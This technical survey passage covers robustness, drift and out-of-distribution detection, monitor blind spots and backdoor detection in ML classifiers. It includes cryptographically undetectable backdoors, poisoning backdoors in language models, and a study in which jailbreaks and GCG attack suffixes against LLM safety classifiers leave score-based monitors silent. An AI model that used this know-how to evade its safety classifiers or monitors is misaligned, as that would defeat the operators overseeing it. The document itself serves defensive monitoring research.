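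Tramèr couldn't rule out that unlimited computing time could provide that much robustness, but pointed to evidence that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing time. The construction uses no extra data. The supplier has therefore either made an unreported breakthrough in classification or overestimated the detector.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector's claimed robustness on CIFAR-10 was 75% at a distance of 2.9, measured as a straight line across all pixels, while the best plain classifier reached 30% at half that distance. Another paper reported success against changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit, which would let an attacker turn a 3 into an 8. Most of the original evaluations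 had used fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones, and researchers later broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks.

The check requires a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for attacks of a stated size, so it can't establish from an AUROC alone whether a result such as the 0.921 for AEGIS is plausible. Boughdiri and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks with a visible patch, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

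Tramèr also proved the converse, which bears more directly on secure design. A plain classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects any input with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Suppose this detector accepted a tampered scan x̂, at distance ε from the original x, under a wrong label. The classifier would then give that wrong label to every input within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x and x̂. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier always gives the correct label, so the detector cannot accept x̂ under a wrong label. The detector therefore covers attacks twice as large as those theource classifier can label correctly on its own.

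This is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that robustness helps detection, and designers can use part of it. For each input it certifies, a certified classifier provides a proof that no change up to a given size alters the answer, so a detector can reject all other inputs. Tramèr found that the best certified results matched the theorem closely. One classifier was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 4 levels, and a detector that other researchers had designed reached 37% at 8 levels. However, a detector built from that classifier by the method above could reject or mislabel up to 61% of untampered images.

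### Experiments with robust models as sources of alarms

Developers usually make a classifier robust by adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether this also improves a model's confidence scores. They compared 71 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models of the same architectures, using untampered images and two attacks. The PGD attack uses the model's internals to calculate the most damaging change, while the Squares attack makes random changes and uses only the model's output.

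On untampered CIFAR-10 images, the mean calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.19 for robust models and 0.67 for ordinary ones. Under PGD attack, the figures were 0.27 and 0.68. The 0.67 is hard to interpret as an average gap, because ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers label about 95% of images correctly, so even a model that was always nearly certain would have an average gap of about 0.05. The formula that Grabinski and colleagues give has an adjustable exponent, and a high setting would give extra weight to the worst-calibrated scores, which may explain the numbers. It is easier to accept their more cautious conclusion that robust models are not always better calibrated, especially on untampered images, but are consistently less confident in their mistakes.

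The results for alarms depended on the attack. Under PGD, ordinary models were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so an alarm for low confidence would have tended to flag the images they classified correctly. Robust models' confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones. On untampered images, images with common corruptions and images altered by Squares, ordinary models separated the two about as well as robust ones. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the ordinary model did best on untampered images, although the comparison included only a few models. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust models learn to cope only with attacks like those in their training. If so, a robust model would give a port whose scanners are wearing out no better alarm than an ordinary model.

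Those attacks were also designed to change the label, not to evade a confidence alarm. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who target the confidence itself. It measures the range of uncertainty an attacker can produce in a model's answer with a limited change to the input. If that range is narrow, the attacker has little ability to keep a doubtful scan from triggering the alarm or to flood the inspectors with false alarms.

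Their theory covers a choice between two classes with unlimited training data. Let z be the true probability of one class for a given input, and let β be the distance an attacker can move the model's output. Ordinary training then leads to the output α = z, which is the correct probability. Adversarial training leads to

α = z − β(2z − 1).

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the robust model gives 0.82 instead of 0.9. Because it starts out less certain, an attacker has to push it further to produce false certainty. False uncertainty is also harder to produce. With two classes, the point of greatest uncertainty is the boundary where the label changes, and adversarial training makes it harder to push inputs to that boundary. Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained models on 8,000 attacked images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and concluded that the models resisted both kinds of manipulation.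 The drawback is that such models are underconfident, so if the port switched to one and kept its old thresholds, inspectors would receive more ordinary scans.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), however, reports attacks that badly distorted confidence scores without changing accuracy, even on models trained to be robust. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have missed them. The paper proposes a certificate that puts an upper limit on the calibration error an attacker can cause.

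Research on out-of-distribution inputs finds less benefit from robustness. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) does report that an extra training term meant to improve robustness also made small CIFAR-10 models significantly better at detecting unfamiliar images. *HALO* (2025) shows the limits of robust training in a two-dimensional toy problem with two classes and a region of outliers. A model could classify inputs and detect outliers perfectly under attack, but training only for robust classification did not produce such a model. Training also had to include attacked outliers, because an attacker can disguise an outlier as a normal input, and training on disguised normal inputs doesn't prepare a model for that.

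*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the largest comparison. It tests 21 detectors with eight sets of outliers on 56 ResNet-50 models that differ only in training method. Adversarially trained models tended to have both lower accuracy and weaker detection. Detection tended to improve with accuracy among models up to the standard version's accuracy of about 76% (rank correlation 0.38), but the correlation was slightly negative above that point (−0.08). Modern training methods that raise accuracy can thus make outliers a little harder to detect.

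The match between model and detector mattered more than either alone. It accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, second only to the type of outlier, at 34%. Alarms based on the model's confidence were particularly sensitive to its mistakes. Their AUROC was 0.91 when the model had classified the normal images correctly and 0.68 when it had misclassified them. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of the model's internal activity, scored 0.90 in both cases. A port that retrains its classifier to resist attacks would therefore have to retest its detector. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors such as GRAM for models with unusual training.

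*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that popular methods for calibrating confidence and for detecting outliers often made it harder to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. So a port has to decide whether it mainly wants to catch unusual scans or scans the model has misread.

### When a model ignores a change

If the port's alarm depends on the confidence of a classifier that tolerates grain, the alarm stays silent while the grain increases.

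Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, examined this conflict using the example of self-driving cars. A car should recognise a pedestrian in rain or snow as confidently as in sunshine, but it should be uncertain about a kind of object not seen in training. For many detectors, developers teach this uncertainty by training the model to give every class equal probability on a set of practice outliers. But rain and unfamiliar objects both make images differ from the training images, so the model may learn to be uncertain about both.

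Their theorem puts a floor under the error on shifted images, such as those taken in rain. In slightly simplified form it is

error on shifted images ≥ C − √(2(L − log K)) − 2d.

K is the number of classes and C is a constant. L measures how far the model is from complete uncertainty on outliers, and reaches its minimum, log K, when the model gives every class equal probability. The distance d reflects how differently a model of the given type can treat shifted images and outliers. As training brings L down towards log K, the square root shrinks towards zero and the floor rises. If d is large, the floor may be too low to matter, so the conflict is strongest when the model can barely distinguish shifted images from outliers.

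Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to the test images. They set each detector to accept 95% of normal images and counted the outliers it accepted.

| Training method | Noisy images classified correctly | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Even spread of belief on outliers | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Energy score, another measure of unfamiliarity | 79.03% | 3.61% |
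| SCONE, an earlier compromise | 78.80% | 7.02% |
| Decoupled uncertainty, the proposed remedy | 88.01% | 5.89% |

All five models classified about 96% of clean images correctly, so a buyer who tested them only on clean images would not have noticed the loss.

The severity of the conflict varies. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the energy score in training, the smallest weight reduced the share of outliers missed from 20.57% to 14.69% without raising the error on noisy images. The largest weight reduced the share missed to 6.11% but raised the error on noisy images from 9.55% to 24.38%. On 200 classes of ImageNet, training for evenly spread class probabilities barely changed accuracy on noisy images and didn't improve detection much.

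Zhang and colleagues' remedy separates two reasons for uncertainty. If a blurred photograph could show a cat or a dog, a model might give even odds with high confidence that those odds are right. It might also give even odds for a photograph of a teapot, but only because it cannot recognize the object. Their model outputs a distribution over possible odds instead of a single set, and is trained to widen that distribution on outliers while keeping the overall uncertainty of the final answer the same. The detector uses the width of the distribution, and the classifier uses the final answer. This worked on CIFAR-10, but the method needs outliers to train on, and on the ImageNet classes the detector still missed 49% of outliers, compared with 58% after ordinary training.

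A simpler option is to give the two jobs to different components. The port could use a classifier that ignores grain and a separate program that measures it. The theorem does not directly apply to detectors with their own output. But the separate program would raise alarms about harmless grain, so someone would have to decide how much grain justifies calling the maintenance team.

Automatic adaptation is meant to make a system resilient, but it can also hide a shift in the data from a monitor. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to new inputs while in use, and Zhang and colleagues note that the usual methods directly encourage confident predictions on shifted data. Suppose the port installs new scanners and the classifier's average confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.80. Adaptation might bring it back to 0.95 by the evening, whether or not the answers are right. A monitor that checked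 confidence once a day, in the evening, would then miss the drop.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, separates the goal of keeping a model accurate from the goal of detecting and describing changes in the data. It calls the connection between a model's errors, its adaptation and real drift "rather vague". *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) states that detectors based on labels work only if changes in a model's performance reliably indicate drift. An operator who wants both adaptation and detection could run a frozen copy of the original model alongside the adapting one and log how far their answers differ.

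### Changes that leave the monitored score alone

A separate monitor can also have blind spots. Suppose the port scores each container by how closely its measured weight matches its declared weight. If containers start arriving 5 tonnes heavier and shippers declare the extra weight, the distribution of scores stays the same even though the cargo has changed a great deal.

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, proved that a common kind of drift monitor can miss a change in the data. The monitor, a conformal test martingale, accumulates evidence that new data no longer resemble old data. When two related quantities follow bell curves, their averages can move together along a certain line without affecting the monitor's score. In simulations, even a very large shift along that line raised no alarm. The monitor used the theoretically ideal score, so a better model would not have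 helped. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) extends the result to images. The experimenters adjusted a stream of handwritten letters until their scores had the same distribution as those of handwritten digits, and the monitor did not detect the letters.

A monitor that used a different score might well have detected either change, so an operator can reduce this problem by tracking several measurements. Pure concept drift is a worse problem because no monitor that uses only the inputs can detect it.

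The banned battery example shows why. In two hypothetical worlds, 5% of the port's containers hold the battery. In world A it is still legal, and the correct label for its scans is "clear". In world B customs banned it this morning, and the correct label is "prohibited". Shippers have not reacted yet, so P(X) is the same in both worlds but P(Y|X) differs.

Let g be any rule that takes a batch of unlabelled scans and decides whether to raise an alarm. Since the scans have the same distribution in both worlds,

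P(g raises an alarm in world B) = P(g raises an alarm in world A).

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false-alarm rate, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 1% chance of detecting the ban, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A larger batch of scans does not help. A more robust model or a second classifier does not help either, because confidence scores, internal states and disagreements between models all come from the same scans.

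*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in practice. In both areas the experimenters tested, pure concept drift caused exactly zero change in every substitute measure they monitored without labels.

In practice, the inputs often change along with the correct labels. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that monitors without labels depend on the assumption that the two tend to change together. This might hold at the port, since some shippers would stop sending the battery after the ban, which would change the scans. Checking often can also help. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes gradual drift in which the data look the same at the beginning and the end but not in between. If two groups of points slowly swap places, a monitor that checks often enough could track the movement,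 while one that compares only the first and last day would find no change.

Otherwise the port needs a small number of new labels. If 5% of containers hold the battery, opening 59 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, since 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95. An inspector who knows the new rule can then compare the contents with the classifier's answer. Random inspections limit harm even without an alarm, and here they also provide detection that more robustness could not.

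### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptography also limits detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, assuming standard cryptography is secure. In one version, the trigger works like a digital signature. Only the supplier can produce inputs with a valid signature, and a buyer who can only query the model can't tell it from one without a backdoor. For certain training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from a buyer who has the model's weights and training data.

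The proof does not show that every backdoor is undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training data. If such an attacker can teach the model a trigger rule, the rule must be learnable. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can therefore recover the rule by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But recovering a rule from examples is a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists, and the defender must first obtain the examples. Possible sources include deliberate test attacks and investigations of past incidents, which is a good reason to keep detailed logs.

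It may be possible to remove a backdoor even when it cannot be detected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The approach builds on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 58, we can pick a random number, say 40, and use the program to calculate 27 + 40 = 67, then 58 − 40 = 18, and finally 67 + 18 = 85. The chance of an error in at least one of the three steps is at most 45%. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a wrong result very unlikely.

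An attacker who has corrupted the program's answer to 27 + 58 gains nothing, because the procedure almost never runs the program on that input. It uses random inputs, for which the program is mostly right. The method can therefore succeed where randomised smoothing fails. Smoothing, a common defence against adversarial inputs, takes a vote among the model's answers for slightly altered copies of the input, and a dishonest supplier can corrupt the answers for all inputs near a chosen one without noticeably reducing accuracy.

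The method requires the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure. Addition has one, and Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to tasks in which the true labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a rule as simple as a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that the presence of a rifle in an X-ray scan follows such a formula or rule. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. Even where it works, the buyer gets safe answers without learning that the supplier was dishonest, and may well buy from the same supplier again.

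## Statistical tests for drift and how they perform in experiments

Two batches of scans will differ a little even if nothing at the port has changed. A drift test measures the distance between recent data and reference data, and raises an alarm if chance alone would seldom produce a distance that large. Statisticians solved this problem decades ago for a single measurement, such as average brightness. The port's problem is harder because a scan has thousands of pixels and new scans arrive all day. The port also cares less about changes in the scans than about whether its classifier is making more mistakes.

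### Comparing two batches

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test handles one number per scan, such as the classifier's score. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference scores that are at most z, and F_new(z) the same share among recent scores. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two shares at any z:

D = max |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose the port compares 500 recent scores with 500 from its reference data. If 50% of the reference scores are at most 0.1 but only 41% of the recent ones are, and no other value gives a wider gap, D is 0.09. With n scores in one batch and m in the other, the alarm threshold for a false-alarm rate α is approximately

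√(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

For α = 5% this comes to 1.358 × 0.0632 ≈ 0.086, so a distance of 0.09 raises an alarm.

Suppose the port runs the test on 32 features of each scan. If the features were independent, 32 tests at 5% would give an 81% chance of at least one false alarm without any drift. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing α by the number of tests. Each test then uses a significance level of about 0.16%, the threshold rises to 1.891 × 0.0632 ≈ 0.120, and a distance of 0.09 no longer raises an alarm. Testing more features can detect more kinds of change, but each change has to be larger to raise an alarm.

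The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test treats all the features together. It uses a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two scans x and y get further apart, with σ setting how fast:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference batch, plus the average within the new batch, minus twice the average between the batches. If scans have an average similarity of 0.60 within each batch and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.10. To see whether chance could explain this, the port can pool the batches, split them at random 1,000 times and recompute the result each time. If 12 of the random splits give 0.10 or more, the p-value is about 1.2%, which is the probability of a result at least this large without drift. The test compares every pair of scans, so batches ten times larger take about a hundred times as much computation.

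A port can also test the classifier's existing outputs instead of the scans. This has a theoretical basis for label shift, because any change in how common the classes are also changes the mix of outputs, provided the classifier has some ability to tell the classes apart. However, the change in outputs may be tiny when one class is rare. If the classifier flags 90% of contraband and 1% of everything else, a rise in contraband from one container in 10,000 to one in 1,000 increases the flagged share from 1.01% to 1.09%. A test on those counts would need about 125,000 scans in each batch for a 50% chance of detecting the change.

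### Which batch tests notice a shift

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods for detecting drift in *Failing Loudly*, and later studies often start from their comparison. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then altered the test sets with noise, rotation, missing classes or adversarial changes, and measured how often each method detected the change at a 5% false-alarm rate. Some methods tested the raw pixels, and others tested a compressed version of each image. One method trained a new model, called a domain classifier, to tell old images from new ones, and raised an alarm if the model did better than chance.

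| What the test used | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier's class probabilities, KS tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Compressed images, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall ran a separate KS test on each of the classifier's class probabilities and applied the Bonferroni correction. Rabanser and colleagues had expected the correction to hurt detection more than it did. With this method, an operator can use an existing classifier to monitor drift without training anything new.

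The averages cover a wide range of detection rates. With 10,000 images, the best method detected heavy noise every time and the faintest noise 10% of the time. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, it detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. It detected 90% of the adversarial shifts with 10,000 images, but those attacks were not designed with the monitor in mind. Rabanser and colleagues point out that many different images share the same compressed version or class probabilities, so an attacker could change the images without changing what the test compares. They don't offer the method as a defence against such attacks.

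The tests also detected a difference between the training and test images of MNIST, which are supposedly split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but it did not harm the classifier's performance.

### Scores for a single input

Batch tests cannot show whether a single scan is abnormal, and they can miss rare attacks. In the earlier example, a network of ports receives 100 attacks among 1,000,000 scans a day. Those attacks can change the KS distance by at most 0.0001, well below the 5% threshold of about 0.0019 for two batches of that size. But if every scan becomes slightly grainier, a batch test can detect the change even though no single scan looks odd.

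Out-of-distribution detectors score each input separately. Hodge and colleagues also use the term for anomaly, novelty and outlier detectors. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. Low confidence suggests an unfamiliar input, but unfamiliar inputs can also get high confidence.

One reason is that confidence discards information. A classifier first calculates a raw score f_k(x) for each class k and then converts the raw scores to probabilities, which depend only on the differences between them. Raw scores of 10 and 2 give the same confidence, 99.97%, as raw scores of 2 and −6. The energy score keeps their overall size:

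E(x) = −ln Σ exp(f_k(x))

The energy is about −10 for the first pair and −2 for the second. Classifiers tend to produce large raw scores, and therefore low energies, for familiar inputs, so the higher energy of −2 would count as more suspicious.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the model's internal features instead. For features z, it measures how far z lies from the average μ of a class, taking into account how the features normally vary together, as described by a covariance matrix Σ:

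d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The detector flags (2, −2) because one feature is high while the other is low, which is rare in normal data.

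Each of these scores is calculated from a single scan, so the base-rate problem affects them fully. Krumpl and colleagues found that the best score also depends on how developers trained the classifier.

### Testing every day without piling up false alarms

A port that runs one batch test a day at a 5% false-alarm rate will get about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). The chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% within two weeks. Repeatedly testing a growing dataset causes a similar problem. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated a standard bound with a 10% error rate. The actual error rate stayed within 10% when the bound was checked once, but quickly exceeded 10% when it was rechecked as data came in.

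One remedy is to divide a fixed total false-alarm rate among all future tests. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, the port could give the test on day i a false-alarm rate of 0.05 × 6/(π²i²), since these rates add up to 5%. For batches of 500, the KS threshold would then rise from 0.092 on the first day to 0.164 on the hundredth, making the monitor steadily less sensitive as the system ages and drift becomes more likely.

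A test can instead accumulate evidence by betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets, scan after scan, that the data have changed. If they have not, the odds are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 euro whatever the strategy. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. If the wealth reaches 100 euros, either the gambler has been very lucky or the data have changed, and the port raises an alarm.

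Ville's inequality puts a number on the luck. Without drift, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c euros is at most 1/c. To see why, let q be the probability that it reaches c within the first T scans, and suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as it does. Because every bet is fair, the expected wealth after T scans is still 1 euro. The gambler has at least c euros with probability q and can never have less than zero, so

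q × c ≤ 1, and therefore q ≤ 1/c.

The result does not depend on T, so if the port raises an alarm at 100 euros, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it watches.

A conformal martingale tests for drift by betting, and it works with almost any kind of data. It gives each new scan a strangeness score and ranks it among the reference scores. If 4 of 99 reference scans are stranger than the new one, the conformal p-value is (4 + u)/100, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Without drift, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A gambler who expects small p-values can make a bet that multiplies their wealth by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 without drift. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, so fourteen in a row would turn 1 euro into about 111.

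The guarantee assumes that without drift the data are exchangeable, meaning that any other order would have been just as likely. At a port, busy Mondays and a Christmas rush break this assumption even when the scanners are working properly.

### WATCH: adapting to mild shifts

An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to any change, including a helpful one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm only when it can't adapt. Its strangeness score usually measures the gap between the model's prediction and the correct answer, so the method needs correct labels.

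WATCH runs two martingales. One looks only at the inputs, and when it detects a change, the other starts to reweight the reference data. If young patients become twice as common, for example, each young patient in the reference data counts double. The conformal p-value then becomes a weighted share, with weights w_i that add up to 1:

p = Σ w_i × (1 if reference case i is stranger than the new case, u if they tie, 0 otherwise)

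The sum includes the new case, which ties with itself. If the model's errors on the new patients match those on the reweighted reference patients, the p-values stay evenly spread and the gambler wins nothing. An alarm therefore means either that P(Y|X) has changed or that the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work. WATCH attributes the alarm to an extreme covariate shift if the inputs-only martingale has also detected a change, and to concept drift otherwise. That diagnosis could be wrong if the change in inputs falls in one of the blind spots that Hallberg Szabadváry described.

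In a test on medical-expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a shift that left the model's prediction ranges at least as reliable as before. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. On CIFAR-10 photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when fewer than half the images were slightly brightened, but it did when 70% were severely brightened.

They also compared how quickly the methods detected concept drift, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1%. On three datasets, WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases after the change, while the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks the model's losses directly, needed 537, 603 and 803. Ordinary martingales were as fast as WATCH, so the reweighting explains its tolerance of mild shifts but not its speed. WATCH's advantage over loss tracking shrank under a weaker guarantee that limits how often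 false alarms occur on average, and on one dataset it disappeared, with 156 cases for WATCH and 154 for loss tracking.

### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

With 10,000 scans in each batch, the 5% threshold for the KS distance is only 0.019. A large port would get alarms about changes that don't affect any answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore propose testing for a rise in the error rate instead of a change in the data.

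Let R_S be the classifier's error rate on reference data, R_T its error rate in use, and ε the increase that the port will tolerate. The method calculates an upper bound U on R_S. After each new label it also updates a lower bound L on R_T, and it raises an alarm when

L > U + ε

Suppose the classifier got 4% of 1,000 labelled reference scans wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the true reference error rate, R_S, below 8.3% with 97.5% confidence. If the port tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points, it raises an alarm once the lower bound on the current error rate exceeds 13.3%. This lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the port can check after every label and still keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas used bounds that adapt to how much the errors vary, which in one simulation reduced the margin for sampling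 error to about 2.5 points.

The method was tested on corrupted handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The results suggest that people can misjudge which changes matter. Motion blur and zigzag lines looked worse to a person than moving the digit sideways, but only the sideways shift consistently harmed the classifier's performance.

If the error rate keeps changing, the method tracks its average since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. After 1,000 days at 4%, a jump to 24% would take 334 days to lift the average above 9%, even if the port knew every error. The port can avoid this by starting a new test every day and acting on the first alarm from any of them. It then loses the lifetime guarantee but gets a minimum average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related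 method whose expected delay is shorter for more harmful shifts.

All of this depends on correct labels, which are scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small number of them by adding labels from another model. Suppose that model labels 10,000 new scans, and by its labels the port's classifier is wrong on 6% of them. On 200 scans that inspectors have checked, the classifier is wrong on 9% by the inspectors' labels but on only 5% by the model's. The model's labels make the classifier look 4 points better than it is, so the corrected estimate is

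6% + (9% − 5%) = 10%.

The estimate is right on average even if the labelling model is bad, although a bad model makes it noisier. The 200 checked scans must be a random sample of current traffic, which a port doesn't have if it mainly opens containers its classifier has flagged. In tests on images, language models and telecommunications, Zhang, Cai and colleagues found that the method gave more accurate and timely warnings than existing methods that use full labels or none.

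An operator without labels can check for drift by looking for disagreement between models. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes a test called Detectron, which trains a second model, the critic, to disagree with the deployed model as much as possible on new data. Similar tests also require the critic to keep agreeing with the deployed model on the training data. If the critic can disagree much more on new data than on normal data, the training data did not determine how to classify the new data, and the deployed model's answers are partly guesswork.

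Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid training a critic for every batch. Their method, D3M, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier whose last layer produces a range of plausible raw scores for each input instead of a single set.
2. Take a batch of normal data, draw many alternative sets of answers from those ranges, and record the highest share of answers that differ from the classifier's own. Repeat with many batches.
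3. In use, calculate the same figure for each new batch and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded figures.

If the highest disagreement is below 12% for 95% of normal batches, a new batch with 17% disagreement raises an alarm. This cutoff sets the false-alarm rate at 5% when there is no shift. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M also detects harmful shifts and doesn't flag harmless ones, under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. In their experiments on image and medical data, D3M raised few false alarms under harmless shifts, and its detection rates were competitive with those of earlier methods. D3M doesn't need the training data after deployment, which helps when those data are medical records. But the alternative models differ only in the last layer, so they mostly agree with one another, and the designers had to add randomness to the models' answers to get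 useful disagreement.

An operator can also estimate accuracy from confidence. If a classifier is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so a fall in average confidence from 95% to 88% suggests a 7-point fall in accuracy. Another method uses the known accuracy on reference data. If that accuracy is 95%, the operator finds the confidence level that 95% of reference scans exceed, then estimates the new accuracy as the share of new scans above that level. Both methods assume that the relationship between confidence and correctness stays the same when the data shift. Zhang, Cai and colleagues note that such assumptions are hard to check, and checking them requires labels that the operator lacks. In the two-world example of the banned battery, every method without labels gives the same result in both worlds.

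### A test on safety classifiers

Safety classifiers screen prompts sent to a language model by scoring how likely each one is to be harmful. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested drift monitors on four of them. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models, while Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion) are language models.

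Each trial in the main experiment, Regime A, was a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. A monitor calculated the KS distance between the latest 100 or 200 scores and an equal number from the start of the stream. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams without a shift. The experiment had 800 trials, 20 for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift and two window sizes. The table gives the average number of prompts between the shift and the alarm.

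| Kind of shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long harmless wrapper | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Known jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Attack suffix | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The attack suffixes came from GCG, an automated search for strings of text that make a chosen classifier score a harmful prompt as safe. Leong meant the long wrappers to hide harmful passages, but the software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, so two-thirds of them contained only harmless text.

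The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 streams. Leong counted 694 of these (86.8%) as valid detections and excluded the rest because the alarm came before the shift or a matching stream without a shift also triggered one. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The monitor took more than twice as long to detect paraphrases with Llama Guard as with DeBERTa, but it took longer to detect attack suffixes with DeBERTa. Settings tuned on one classifier may therefore not suit another.

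Leong states that the experiment behind the 86.8% measures detection of a change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. The prompts before the shift were harmless and those after it were mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier would give the later prompts much higher scores and set off the monitor.

In Regime B, real jailbreak prompts followed the harmless ones, again from a fixed point in the stream. The monitor detected 17 of 20 shifts (10 of 10 for Llama Guard and 7 of 10 for DeBERTa), after an average of 32.6 prompts. Because the timing of the shift was artificial, the experiment did not test drift as it happens in practice.

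Regime C tested successful attacks. Leong took 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa and sent them through all four classifiers. DeBERTa scored the prompts that kept their suffixes at about 0.01, the same as ordinary harmless prompts, and its monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for normal traffic, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. That is not a reliable detection rate, because all the runs reused the same 22 prompts and the software had cut the suffix off four of them, but the direction of the result is more informative. A monitor on the attacked classifier's scores is least likely to raise an alarm when the attack succeeds, because a successful attack makes the scores look normal.

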